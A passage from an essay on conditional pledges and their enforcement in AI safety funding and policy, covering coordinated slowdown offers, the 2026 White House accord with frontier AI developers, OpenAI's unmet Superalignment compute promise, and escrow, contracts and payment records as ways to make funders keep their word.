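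The companies' 2026 request for an antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown also implies an offer to slow down if the others do. Three companies could each promise to stop training larger models if the other two stop, and an inspector could check all three on the same day. If each instead required every serious developer in the world to stop, a single refusal would cancel the arrangement. Pledges of money are easier to verify than pledges of restraint, because a bank can confirm a deposit, while an inspector needs access to data centres.

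In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a step towards self-regulation. Its main terms concern independent audits and internal controls, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

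The accord had no published timetable for its first two months. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines in early December. The companies must set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December, and have internal controls and independent compliance committees in place by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments depends on what the other signatories do, so no company can use a rival's delay as an excuse. The commitments also give a company no way to offer more on condition that its rivals do the same.

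It is much easier for outsiders to check whether a committee exists by a certain date than to check compliance with the Dumfries House Principles, which several leading developers signed in the UK in the same week. LaCasse reports that the principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and that it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

MIRI has used a much simpler condition. Alongside a 2025 book by two of its leaders, it asked people to promise to march in Washington against the development of superintelligent AI if 100,000 people made the same promise. The threshold is easy to understand, and nobody has to march in a small crowd. But signing a web form takes little effort, so far fewer than 100,000 people might march even if the pledge reaches its target.

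When a company says it would support shared testing "if our competitors did their part", a fundraiser can offer to turn that statement into a pledge.

| Part of the pledge | Vague version | Version that an organiser can clear |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Support shared testing | Pay $10m towards the facility |
| Condition | Competitors do their part | Other funders deposit at least $40m |
| Evidence | The company's own judgement | A statement from the bank holding the money |
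| Date | When the time is right | 1 June |

The second version depends on the total from all other funders, including foundations and governments. It doesn't refer to what any particular rival pays, which should reduce the antitrust risk. An independent organiser can also keep the individual pledges private and publish only the result. If the company refuses to fill in any of the four rows, the fundraiser can learn little from its original statement about whether it will pay.

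### Making people keep their promises

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new group, the Superalignment team, was to lead the research. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

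The promise included a figure but lacked most of what would have made it enforceable. It set no yearly amounts for the team, so OpenAI could fall behind without clearly breaking its word. OpenAI made the promise to its own staff and the public, and no outside organisation had a contract entitling it to the computing power. Nor did the company publish usage records that outsiders could check. If a foundation had pledged money on condition that OpenAI kept this promise, an organiser couldn't have verified the condition and cleared the pledge.

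Enforcement matters most when a project can survive one funder's default. If the $50m facility can't go ahead without a funder's $10m, that funder has little reason to default unless its circumstances change. If the others would cover the gap, the funder saves the full $10m by defaulting. In the research fund, a supporter that withholds $50,000 loses only $12,500 of benefit, so a deposit would have to exceed $37,500, or three quarters of the pledge, to make defaulting unprofitable.

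The simplest protection is *escrow*, in which an independent party holds the money and releases it once the conditions are met. The organiser then clears deposits instead of promises. Escrow is especially useful for demanding conditions like E's, which would fail if a single payment were missing. To avoid tying up the money for long, the organiser can collect signatures first and ask for deposits only in the last few weeks. The funder can also name a second use for its money if the round fails, as the forum post *Conditional Donations* suggests for ordinary donors.

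Escrow doesn't work as well for computing or staff time, which a company can't hand over in advance. A contract can instead set quarterly amounts and require a cash payment for any shortfall. Courts don't always enforce a simple promise to make a gift, though US courts are more willing to when a charity has relied on the promise, for example by signing a lease. A written agreement in which each funder commits in return for the others' commitments is usually safer, but lawyers should check the rules in every country involved.

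A stronger institution can also take on the risk of late payment. In the vaccine scheme, the World Bank agreed to provide the money on schedule even if a donor was late, so manufacturers didn't have to judge each government's reliability. A large foundation could do the same for a testing facility and recover the money from any funder that defaulted.

Promises can raise contributions even when nobody enforces them. When Schmidt and Ockenfels's groups negotiated a common minimum without enforcement, they promised 78% of the best amount and gave 52%. Enforcement raised what they gave by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 points when people made separate promises and 14 when they negotiated a full list, so a contract increases giving more when the group has a good rule to put in it.

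Publishing a payment record is the cheapest way to enforce pledges, and it suits funders that will meet again in later rounds. For each pledge, the organiser can list the amount, the condition, the date the condition was met and the date the money arrived. If a funder has paid three earlier pledges within a month, others can reasonably count its next one before the deposit arrives. A funder with two unpaid pledges should have to deposit its money before the organiser includes it in the clearing.
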